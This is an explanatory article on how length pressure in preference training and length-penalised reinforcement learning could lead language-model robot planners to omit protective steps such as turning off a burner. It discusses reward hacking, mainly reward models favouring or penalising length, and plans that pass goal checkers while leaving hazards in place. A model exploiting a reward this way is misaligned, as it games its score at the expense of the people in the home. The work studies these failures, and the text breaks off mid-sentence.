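# Length pressure in preference training and the loss of protective steps from robot plans

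## Robot plans, goal conditions and the steps nobody asks for

Length pressure is any part of a language model's training that makes a long output score worse than a shorter one. Developers apply it because models trained on people's preferences tend to become wordy, and longer outputs take longer to generate and read. In a chat assistant, length pressure usually just shortens the answers. But some language models write plans for household robots, and the steps in those plans are physical actions. A few of these actions, such as turning off a burner or closing a tap, aren't needed to make dinner but prevent fires or flooding. Whether training for brevity teaches a robot planner to omit them is an open question.

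### From instruction to action list

A planner is a language model that turns an instruction and a scene description into a list of actions for a robot. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places the planner in the middle of a robot's software, where it determines which short subgoals to issue and in what order, and a controller below it converts each subgoal into movement. For example, the planner writes "turn on the stove" and the controller sets the angle of the wrist.

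*SAGE* (2026), which describes a planner for a simulated home, defines a household task as a sentence in ordinary language together with a short text observation of the opening scene and a list of the objects in view. Each action the model may use has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For instance, a robot cannot pick up a cup it has not found, so a plan that starts with picking up the cup is invalid, even if it sounds sensible.

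A program needs a formal statement of the end state, called the goal condition, to decide whether a plan succeeded. Every activity in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford library of 1,000 household activities for simulated robots, specifies the objects, the starting conditions and the goal conditions. In the gift-basket activity, the goal is that each of four baskets holds a candle, a cheese, a butter cookie and a bow. A statement of this sort, which is either true or false of the scene, is called a predicate. Under BEHAVIOR's *Evaluation and Rules*, the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge scores a run by the share of goal predicates that are true when the episode ends.

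Shi and colleagues' checker starts from the initial state and applies the effects of each action in order. If a precondition fails, it records an error and continues through the plan. It then compares the final state with the goal. A plan that meets every goal predicate without errors earns a "strict pass". If a plan puts a candle in a closed basket without opening it first, the candle may still count toward the goal, but the recorded error prevents a strict pass.

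A checker of this kind tests only what someone wrote into the goal condition and the action rules. If no goal predicate mentions the burner, a plan can pass with the burner still on. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a test of 18 language models on household tasks, is looser about timing and counts a goal about the state of the scene as met if it held at any moment of the run. Whatever the robot leaves running afterwards then matters even less.

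### Ten steps to a bowl of pasta

BEHAVIOR's *cook_noodles-0* activity has this gap. Its kitchen contains a stove, a sink that supplies water, a stockpot, a lid, and a tub of dry noodles on the counter. The only goal condition is that cooked noodles exist. The stove and sink must be in the room for the task to load, but no predicate covers the state the robot leaves them in.

In a slightly fuller example, a user says "Cook the pasta and put it in the bowl", and the goal condition is only that cooked pasta is in the bowl. A planner might return these ten actions.

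| No. | Action | Role | Result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn on the tap | The goal needs it | No water |
| 2 | Fill the pot at the tap | The goal needs it | The pot stays empty |
| 3 | Turn off the tap | Protective step | Pasta still reaches the bowl; the sink may overflow |
| 4 | Put the lid on the counter, where it already lies | Filler | Nothing changes |
| 5 | Put the pot on the burner | The goal needs it | The water stays cold |
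| 6 | Turn on the burner | The goal needs it | The water stays cold |
| 7 | Pour the pasta into the pot | The goal needs it | The pasta stays dry |
| 8 | Wait until the pasta is cooked | The goal needs it | Raw pasta |
| 9 | Turn off the burner | Protective step | Pasta still reaches the bowl; the burner stays on |
| 10 | Tip the pasta into the bowl | The goal needs it | The bowl stays empty |

A protective step is an action that prevents harm but that neither the instruction nor the goal condition requires. Filler is any words or actions that can be removed without changing the plan's result or safety. The checker passes the full plan, the nine actions left after removing those that involve the lid, and the seven left after also removing actions 3 and 9. Its verdict therefore doesn't distinguish protective steps from filler, although the user could see the difference in the kitchen.

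Existing error categories do not capture the difference either. Li and colleagues count "missing step" errors (19.5%), where a plan fails because the model overlooked a precondition, such as opening a closed fridge before reaching inside. They also count "additional step" errors (14.2%), which often occur when a model tries to bring about something that is already true, as with the lid. By these definitions, a plan without action 9 has no missing step, because tipping pasta into a bowl does not require a cold stove.

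*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tests how safely models carry out household tasks in simulation, does make this distinction. Each task has a task goal and a separate set of safety goals. A safety goal becomes active when the robot does something risky, and it is called a "post-caution" if the robot must satisfy it after the risky action. In one of the paper's examples, cooking noodles, turning on the stove activates the goal that the stove be off again. The paper's 30 safety principles include turning off burners and sinks after use, which correspond to actions 9 and 3 in the pasta plan. Post-cautions make up 75.8% of the benchmark's 388 risks, so the pasta plan's two protective steps belong to its most common type.

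Lu and colleagues wrote the burner principle as a predicate that a machine can verify, so there is no technical obstacle to adding "the stove is off" to a goal condition. If a task designer adds it, action 9 becomes necessary to reach the goal. Whether an action is protective in the sense used here therefore depends on how the designer defines the task as well as on what happens in the kitchen.

### How training shapes what a planner writes

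A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and score, a rule that maps situations to probabilities in this way is called a policy. Training changes the policy by making some outputs more probable and others less.

Developers usually begin with supervised examples, which the model learns to imitate. Preference training comes next, and adjusts the model toward outputs that people or other models judged better in comparisons. A judge reads two outputs for the same request and picks one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives any output a score, *r*. In the standard recipe the scores have to fit the following rule for the probability that the judge prefers output A to output B:

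P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, they are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. Only the differences between scores matter. The reward model also learns any features that correlated with the judges' choices, including length.

The score then serves as the training signal. The model writes several outputs for one request, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that did well relative to the rest. Left to itself this process can drift toward odd text that happens to score highly, so developers commonly subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximize becomes

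average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *y* is an output, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie, and β sets the strength of the pull. This pull matters for the pasta. If the starting model nearly always turns off the burner, a policy that stops doing so incurs a cost, even when the reward is the same with the step and without it.

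The KL term protects steps only to the extent that the starting model includes them, and not every developer uses it. Shi and colleagues switched it off because, they argued, their supervised starting model already acts as a strong prior. They had trained that model on a larger model's plans, sampling several per task and keeping only the shortest one that earned a strict pass. The planner had therefore learned from plans selected for brevity before reinforcement learning began.

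Their work also shows that a planner's reward need not come from anyone's preferences. It has a term for format, a term for length and an answer term that the checker computes:

R = (−0.5 + 2.5 G) − 1 (if any precondition fails) + 0.5 (if the whole goal is met)

Here *G* is the share of goal predicates that the plan satisfies. Under this formula the ten-action pasta plan scores −0.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. The plan that leaves the tap running and the burner lit also scores 2.5. If both plans have the correct format, only the length term can make their scores differ.

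### Reasoning, explanation and actions

A planner's response can contain reasoning, explanation and a list of actions, and a shorter response may have less of any of them. The reasoning is what the model writes before it answers ("the water comes from the sink, so the pot has to go there"). The explanation is addressed to the user, such as a remark that the bowl will be hot. The robot executes the list of actions.

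Cutting different parts of the model's output has different effects. Cutting the explanation gives the user less information but doesn't change what the robot does. Cutting the reasoning removes no action directly, but it may remove the passage where the model would have worked out that the stove was still on. Only cutting the action list can directly remove the protective step.

The effect of a length penalty depends heavily on the unit in which a developer measures length. Shi and colleagues penalize tokens across the whole response and explicitly treat the number of commands as a separate measure. On their held-out BEHAVIOR tasks, the supervised planner issued an average of 18.4 commands with a one-armed robot and 13.8 with a two-armed one. After reinforcement learning without the length term in the reward, the planner wrote 999 tokens per response on the same tasks. If each command takes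 about fifteen tokens, which is a guess, the commands make up less than a third of the response. A token penalty can therefore remove plenty of other text before it removes the command to turn off the burner, but once that text is gone, most of what remains is the action list.

Contest rules count actions or physical effort instead. The 2026 contest of EmbodiedBench, a test suite for robot agents that work from images, ranks entries by success rate and breaks ties in favor of fewer steps. The BEHAVIOR Challenge breaks ties by simulated time, distance travelled and hand movement, and a trip back to the stove adds to all three. The pressure is slight, because tie-breakers affect only entries with equal success and a ranking rule is not a training reward. Unlike a token count, though, these rules apply directly to the robot's actions.

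### The claim as a chain of four links

The claim that length pressure strips protective steps from robot plans consists of four links:

1. Training charges for length.
2. The charge reaches the action list.
3. Nothing else in the reward pays for the protective step.
4. The trained planner therefore omits it.

The claim fails if any link in its chain fails, and the links rest on different kinds of evidence, so each needs examining in turn. The length penalty in training is often documented, since developers publish their reward formulas, but a small penalty may only offset a reward model's bias toward long answers. Whether the penalty shortens the action list depends on the unit used to measure length and on how much reasoning the model can cut instead.

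The assumption that the protective step receives no other credit is most plausible when the reward comes from a goal checker, as the pasta arithmetic suggests. It is less plausible when people compare plans, because a person who reads two plans side by side may well prefer the one that turns off the burner. Training that strongly penalizes departures from a careful starting model could also preserve the step, even if the reward gives it no credit.

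The omission itself is the hardest to attribute to length pressure, since planners leave burners on for other reasons. Lu and colleagues found that agents frequently complete a task while violating its safety conditions, and Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, found that models recognize kitchen hazards far more often than they remove them. Neither result involves a length penalty. The set of available actions can also cause the omission. The basic set of 14 actions that Shi and colleagues used for their smaller benchmark has a command to switch a device on but none to switch it off, so no plan written with it could turn off a burner, however the planner was trained. They added the missing command for the larger benchmark, where some goals require a device to be off. A finished plan doesn't show whether a step is missing because of the action set or because of length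 pressure. Separating the two would require training two copies of the same planner, one with a length penalty and one without, and counting the burners each leaves on. No known experiment has done this.

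## Why reward models and judges score by length

Length is one of the easiest patterns for a reward model to learn from the judges' choices, even though developers don't write a rule about it into the model. The reward models that researchers measured in 2023 gave longer answers higher scores. Several newer ones give wordy answers lower scores, at least on math problems. A planner trained against one of those could lose reward for extra words even if its reward formula contains no length penalty.

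### Fitting scores to pairs of answers

The rule that turns the gap between two scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. To fit a reward model with it, developers run both answers of a pair through the model, read off the two scores and compute a loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

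The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all pairs. Pairs that the model orders wrongly affect each step much more than pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

Suppose a reward model could detect only which of two answers is longer. All it could do is give the longer one a fixed lead, *d*. If the longer answer won a share *p* of the comparisons, the lead that minimizes the loss is

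d = ln(p / (1 − p))

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three public datasets. Those shares give the longer answer leads of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 points. If the shorter answer won 55% of the time, the lead would be −0.20, and the same procedure would produce a model that marks length down. A real reward model is trained on the whole text, but a length term still lowers its loss whenever the longer answer's win rate differs from 50% and nothing else the model has learned accounts for the difference.

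### What the comparisons cannot separate

Judges often prefer longer answers for good reasons. Suppose a user asks how to cook pasta. One answer ends with "drain it and turn off the burner", the other stops at "boil for ten minutes", and a careful judge picks the first. The judge may value turning off the burner or may simply value length, and a reward model can predict the choice equally well by rewarding either one. Distinguishing the two requires pairs in which the longer answer lacks the useful content, such as a padded answer without the burner step and a short answer with it.

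More comparisons of the same kind don't help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different scoring functions fit the same set of preferences, however large the set is. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as a constant added to every score for one prompt. But confusing length with content matters, because training then searches for outputs that score well, and the easiest of these to produce may have the length without the content.

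*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram in which length is a confounder, a factor linked to both an answer's content and the label it receives. Fuller answers take more words, which links length to content. Annotators may also favor long answers because they are long, which links length directly to the label. The dataset contains only the labels, so it doesn't show how much each link contributed.

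Length is also easier to learn than most alternatives. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between their reward models' scores for the chosen and rejected answers over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the models had learned little from them. When a model scored one answer far above the other, it was mostly following length, and this was also true of the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has an outsized effect on training.

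### The measurements of 2023 and 2024

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of comparisons, then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. WebGPT contains questions with answers that people compared. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes used as a measure of preference. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote one answer when prompted for good behavior and the other when prompted for bad behavior.

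| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after reinforcement learning | Share of score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The correlations were computed within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain them. The last column shows how much the score improved among outputs of similar length, grouped into bins of 20 tokens. On WebGPT, almost nothing improved except length. Stack looks better, partly because its starting model already wrote close to the length limit, so its answers could not get much longer. The dataset with the weakest preference for long answers produced the reward model with the strongest correlation, so the imbalance in the data does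 not reliably predict the reward model's length bias.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the full reward model. On RLCD, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one, 64% to 63%. The researchers acknowledge that these annotators may favor length, but that is unlikely to fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight samples from the starting model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They hypothesize that the KL term penalized repetition, so the policy reached its target length with more descriptive text.

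Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 outputs of a supervised model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. Scores rose with length, which they interpreted as a departure from what people want. This pattern alone can't establish that, because the longer outputs may also have been more helpful.

Many developers replace human judges with language models to save money. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about five cents per comparison for GPT-4, a fifteenth of what they estimated a person would cost. They generated 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, one of them for a travel blog about Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare pairs in both orders. They recorded a draw when the two verdicts differed. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference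 in word count was large.

Saito and colleagues point out that the longer blogs might have been better, so they examined human choices in the Anthropic data. When people had chosen the longer answer, the language model judges usually agreed. When people had chosen the shorter one, agreement was low because the judges still chose the longer one. On a measure of how much a judge's agreement with people depends on length, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Both models are now several generations old. An earlier test they cite padded lists by repeating items, which fooled GPT-4 less than 10% of the time but GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore reject obvious filler and still favor longer answers when the extra words looked like content.

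Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model's own probabilities so that chosen answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. The implied score of an answer is β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), which measures how far training has raised its probability above the starting model's. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found length bias in DPO too, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The chosen answers in their training data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, with mean lengths of 79.6 and 75.7 in the Anthropic dialogues and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. Yet the models they trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them outside the range of the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

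The form of the training objective shows one way in which a difference of 5% to 8% can grow so much. The policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL charge is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

so any gap in score is divided by β and then exponentiated. Suppose a reward model credits each extra token with 0.002 points, an invented figure. Fifty extra tokens earn 0.1 points, which under the Bradley–Terry rule corresponds to a judge choosing the longer answer 52.5% of the time. After training with β = 0.5, the odds of the longer output against the shorter one are 1.2 times what they were in the starting model. With β = 0.05 they are 7.4 times as high. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction matches what Park and colleagues saw.

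The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) treats length bias as the most common form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. According to the survey, a reward model has to compress everything that makes an answer good, including accuracy, relevance and concision, into one number. Features that are easy to represent survive this compression better than subtle ones. Length survives because raters often take it as a sign of thoroughness, and adding words is easier for a policy than improving the content. The survey also describes reward models that grade reasoning step by step and give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is unchanged.

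### Newer reward models that mark wordy answers down

On this account, length is an easy way to gain points, but a study from March 2026 found the opposite in recent models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One is an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa language model. The other four, three from Skywork's second-generation series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, rank near the top on a standard benchmark for reward models.

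Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be much wordier without changing its answer, raising the average to 477 words. Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against the concise correct one, then against the verbose one. A reward model without length bias would pick the correct solution equally often in both tests.

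| Reward model | Picks the correct solution when it is concise | Picks the correct solution when it is verbose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model's score of 83.7% has little to do with math. It does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length, and it improves only when the correct solution is far longer. The four newer models can usually tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but they are less accurate when the correct solution is long. The AllenAI model scores a short wrong solution above a long correct one nearly half the time.

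A further test makes it unlikely that mistakes introduced by the rewriting are the main cause of the lower scores. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise correct solutions, and removed it. Accuracy on verbose solutions then rose from 56.2% to 75.5% in the AllenAI model, whose accuracy on concise solutions barely changed, and from 71.0% to 81.4% in the Skywork-Qwen-8B model. In the Llama-based Skywork model, however, it rose by only about two points.

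Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. The makers of the newer models curated their comparisons to remove the preference for long answers, and appear to have overcorrected. This fits the behavior of the length-only scorer, whose lead turns negative once shorter answers win more than half the time. The explanation is an inference, because Fein and colleagues examined finished models and did not retrain any on different data.

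The same four models do not penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety, all four tend to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for the DeBERTa model). These correlations pool many different prompts, some of which call for long answers. Fein and colleagues also computed the correlation among 64 answers that one small model wrote to the same prompt, which is closer to what a policy encounters in training. On GSM8K it was close to zero for the four newer models, between −0.02 and +0.03. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, three of them had slightly positive correlations, up to +0.13, and the AllenAI model had a slightly negative one, −0.06.

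Current reward models can strongly favor the shorter answer when the other is deliberately padded. When answers vary naturally in length, the effect is small, and whether length raises or lowers the score depends on the model and the task. Wang and colleagues' compression argument still explains why a length feature remains in the score, but whether that feature adds or subtracts points depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

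### What each direction means for the pasta plan

These measurements come from chat answers, summaries and math solutions, not robot plans, so their consequences for the pasta plan are inferred. They apply only to planners whose reward comes from comparisons, not to planners like Shi and colleagues', which a goal checker scores.

Suppose a reward model favors length and each command takes fifteen tokens. The ten-action plan then has 150 tokens, and the seven-action plan that leaves the tap running and the burner lit has 105. The shorter plan loses some points for the missing 45 tokens, but it can regain them by adding three sentences about how to serve the pasta or more steps involving the lid. The length bias rewards "turn off the burner" the same as any four words of filler, so it gives the planner no reason to drop the protective steps and no particular reason to include them. A reward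 model that grades each step separately and favors longer steps would reward a wordier command to turn on the burner without requiring a command to turn it off.

Singhal and colleagues' length-only experiment suggests that length pressure does less harm when training stays close to a careful starting model. Their policy filled its extra length with text that judges liked better. If the starting planner usually turns off the burner, longer plans may include that step more often, because the starting planner tends to add it when it writes more. No one appears to have tested this on plans.

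A judge that favors length creates a different risk because its verdicts become the training data. Suppose one plan is short and turns off the burner, while another is long and chatty and leaves it on. A person would probably choose the first. In 2023, GPT-4 often chose the longer answer when people chose the shorter one, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to score the longer plan higher.

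A reward model that favors brevity gives the seven-action plan an advantage because it is 45 tokens shorter. Dropping the pointless action with the lid saves 15 of those tokens and dropping the two protective steps saves the other 30, so two thirds of the advantage comes from making the kitchen less safe. The protective steps stay in the plan only if the reward model has separately learned to value them enough to outweigh the length penalty. That could happen if the people or models who compared plans noticed the burner, but the data may contain too few such cases.

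The length penalty for a single step is probably small. Fein and colleagues found a drop in accuracy when the correct solution was almost 300 words longer than the incorrect one, but "turn off the burner" is only four words. Among answers whose length varied naturally, the correlation was weak. A small penalty can still matter when nothing else in the reward favors the step and a low β magnifies differences in reward.

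A length penalty inside the learned score would also be hard to notice, because a developer who checks the reward formula for a length term would find none. The first link in the claim, that training penalizes length, can therefore hold without any documented penalty. If the developer expects the usual bias toward long answers and adds a length penalty to offset it, training penalizes each protective step twice. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' training runs, a length penalty shortened the answers but also made the model overconfident.

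## Length penalties and length-corrected rewards

Developers can change the reward model so that it stops giving or taking points for length alone, or they can keep the task reward and add a length penalty, usually to save computing time. If a developer removes only the length bias, the pasta plan's command to turn off the burner should keep whatever credit the judges gave it for its content. A length penalty deducts reward from the plan for including the command, unless some rule exempts it.

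### A fixed charge per token

The simplest correction subtracts the same amount for every token:

r′(y) = r(y) − α · |y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in output *y*, and α is the penalty per token. The penalty applies to every token in every output, whether the output is good or bad.

The per-token penalty α has to match the reward model's length bias. If the model adds 0.002 points per token, the invented figure used earlier, then α = 0.002 cancels the bias, while α = 0.003 makes each token lower the corrected reward by 0.001 points.

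A single per-token penalty can't correct length bias at every length, because the bias isn't linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose almost linearly with length among short answers, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. A penalty large enough to cancel the rise among short answers is too large for longer ones, where extra tokens don't raise the score.

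### Taking length out of the reward model

*ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to repair the reward model itself. It gives the model two outputs, or heads, trained on the same human comparisons, and uses a special loss to push the length signal into one head and the quality signal into the other. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head, with no length penalty. The method assumes a roughly linear relation between length and score, an assumption that Zhao and colleagues set out to drop.

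Their alternative has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up the usual length bias. Next they train a much smaller model that sees only the length of an answer and tries to predict the reward model's score. Whatever it predicts well must come from length or from something that travels with length. In the last stage they retrain the reward model with the loss

loss = |ρ(r, r̂)| + Bradley–Terry loss

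where *r* is the reward model's score, *r̂* is the small model's prediction from length, and ρ is the correlation between them across a batch. The correlation term pushes the score away from anything length can predict, while the Bradley–Terry term keeps it faithful to the judges' choices. The two models take turns, switching every eight training steps, so that the small one keeps up with whatever bias remains.

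Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, with reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. Their correction lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the rest, and slightly lowered it overall. They argue that the lost accuracy did not reflect real skill, since a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the pairs where the longer answer was chosen. That is probably right for much of the loss, though some longer answers are chosen for their content.

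In robot plans, too, if the plans that turn off the burner are usually longer in the data, the reward for that step correlates with length, and a loss that drives this correlation toward zero can remove some of that reward along with the length bias.

### The regularizer for direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, so Park and colleagues put the fixed charge into the quantity that training maximizes:

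average of r(y) − α · |y| − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy that maximizes it is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^((r(y) − α|y|)/β)

The strength of the pull toward the starting model, β, divides both the score and the length penalty. A penalty that exactly offsets the length bias therefore does so at any β, but the effect of a penalty that is too large grows as β shrinks, just as the effect of the original bias did.

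In practice the change amounts to one extra term in the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) + α|chosen| − α|rejected|)

where *s* is the implied score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The term works by reweighting the comparisons. At the start of training the implied scores are equal, so with α = 0.01 a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter pulls on the model with a weight of 0.73, and a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer pulls with 0.27. The model still learns from both, but the pair won by the shorter answer counts 2.7 times as much. Pairs of equal length are unaffected.

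Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 on the Anthropic dialogues, which kept answers close to the length of the supervised model's, whereas ordinary DPO roughly doubled it. At the same β, GPT-4 win rates rose a little on dialogue and fell a little on Reddit summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The gains were larger when runs were matched for length. A regularized run with a low β won up to about 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries than an unregularized run of the same length with β = 0.5.

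Those better runs had also moved further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. This is a drawback for a planner, because the pull toward a careful starting model helps keep the burner step in the plan. A length regularizer lets the developer weaken that pull without the usual growth in length, which removes one reason to keep it strong.

### Why a simple penalty fails on checkable tasks

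In reinforcement learning on math, logic or code, a program checks each answer, so the reward does not reflect a judge's preference for long answers, but outputs still grow longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, tracks simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt and finds that it used more and more tokens on them as training went on.

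Most of the methods below compare responses within a group. The model writes, say, 16 responses to one prompt, and each response receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. The standard way to add length pressure is to replace the task reward R with R + λ · S, where S is a length score and λ is its weight.

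Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in 2025, has a widely copied length score. Among the responses to one prompt, with shortest length ℓmin and longest ℓmax, a correct response of length ℓ gets

S = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓmin) / (ℓmax − ℓmin)

An incorrect response gets the same length adjustment as a correct response of equal length, or zero, whichever is lower. If the group runs from 400 to 1,200 tokens, a correct 400-token answer gains 0.5, a wrong 400-token answer gets no adjustment, and a 1,200-token answer loses 0.5 whether or not it is correct. The model therefore learns to keep its wrong answers short, which discourages it from exploring long solutions to problems it can't yet solve.

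Kimi's developers applied the score only in a late stage of training and warned that using it early could do harm. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, used it from the start on logic puzzles. Responses became very short and accuracy became unstable. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, also saw training collapse with the Kimi score and left its results out of their comparison.

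Li, Lou and colleagues trace such failures to adding the length score S to the task reward R. When a response's advantage contains R + λS, the model can raise its reward by shortening its output even if it learns nothing about the task. If all 16 responses pass the check, R is the same for each and the advantage reduces to (S − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S). The weight λ cancels, so a light penalty has the same effect on the advantage as a heavy one whenever the checker scores all the responses equally.

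### Charging only correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, tie the penalty to success by multiplying instead of adding:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The standardized length *z* is the response's length minus the mean length of the correct responses to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. If the correct responses average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, and α = 0.2, a correct response gets a reward of 0.946 at 800 tokens, 0.9 at 1,000 tokens, and 0.854 at 1,200 tokens. Wrong responses get 0 at any length, and because α is below 1, a long correct response always gets a higher reward than a short wrong one.

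The penalty applies to every token, in both the reasoning and the answer, and has no minimum length below which it stops. The mean length is computed from the group, so it falls as the responses shrink, and a response shorter than the others still gets a higher reward however short they have all become.

Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model for only 100 steps and report that it used about 50% fewer tokens on grade-school math with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on the harder MATH set with a 1% loss of accuracy, and 16% fewer on competition problems with slightly higher accuracy. Other groups got worse results from the same reward. Li, Lou and colleagues trained with it for 800 steps, and accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH fell from 87.2% to 76.0% with a weak penalty and to 60.5% with a stronger one, while competition scores held up. Short training runs may therefore hide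 part of the loss of accuracy. On Yuan and colleagues' logic puzzles, a model trained with the reward scored 68%, against 79% for one trained without any length term.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Short-RL, restricts the penalty in three ways. A correctness gate limits it to responses that the checker has passed, and computes the shortest and longest lengths from those alone. A tolerance band exempts any correct response within 200 tokens of the shortest correct one. And a stability rule switches the penalty off whenever accuracy in the current batch falls more than five percentage points below its best level so far. When the penalty is on, the length term for a correct response is

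- 0.5, if ℓ ≤ ℓmin + 200
- 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓmin) / (ℓmax − ℓmin), if it is longer

In a group of correct responses with 400, 550, 700 and 1,200 tokens, the first two both get a reward of 0.5, the third gets 0.125 and the last gets −0.5. Length doesn't affect the reward inside the band, but in this group a single token past its edge lowers the reward by about 0.25.

| Training setup | Accuracy, no length term | Accuracy, Short-RL | Tokens per response during training, no length term | Tokens per response during training, Short-RL |
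|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79% | 93% | 1,477 | 889 |
| DeepScaleR (math) | 47.2% | 48.0% | 2,523 | 1,692 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (math) | 43.0% | 42.9% | 746 | 660 |
| SimpleRL-Reason (math) | 42.2% | 43.9% | 703 | 554 |

When Yuan and colleagues set the width of the band to zero on the logic puzzles, responses were shortest and accuracy dropped. Widths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens gave similar accuracy. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes as open questions both why applying the length penalty only to correct answers prevents the collapse and when even these rewards become unstable.

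Yuan and colleagues list dependence on the checker among the limitations. If the checker passes incorrect responses, the length pressure applies to those too. For example, a goal checker that ignores the burner passes the seven-action pasta plan, which may then become the shortest response marked correct and set the reference length for the others. A 200-token band would still leave room for the two protective steps, which take about 30 tokens, provided the rest of the response hasn't used up the band. Shi and colleagues adapted this scheme for their household planner, with a wider band for hard tasks.

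*ExpThink* (2026) goes further by recording the shortest correct response the model has produced for each problem and using it as the target. The motivation is that after about 55 training steps, the average response was still about 6,300 tokens long, about 5,400 more than the average of those shortest correct responses. On a household task with an incomplete goal condition, a single plan that left the burner on and still passed could set the target from then on.

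### Budgets instead of rankings

All the penalties so far, apart from the fixed charge per token, compare a response with others to the same prompt. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a token budget B and charge only for the excess:

cost = max((ℓ − B) / B, 0)
reward = R − λ · cost

The price λ changes during training. After each batch, the method raises it if the average response exceeded the budget and lowers it if the average fell short:

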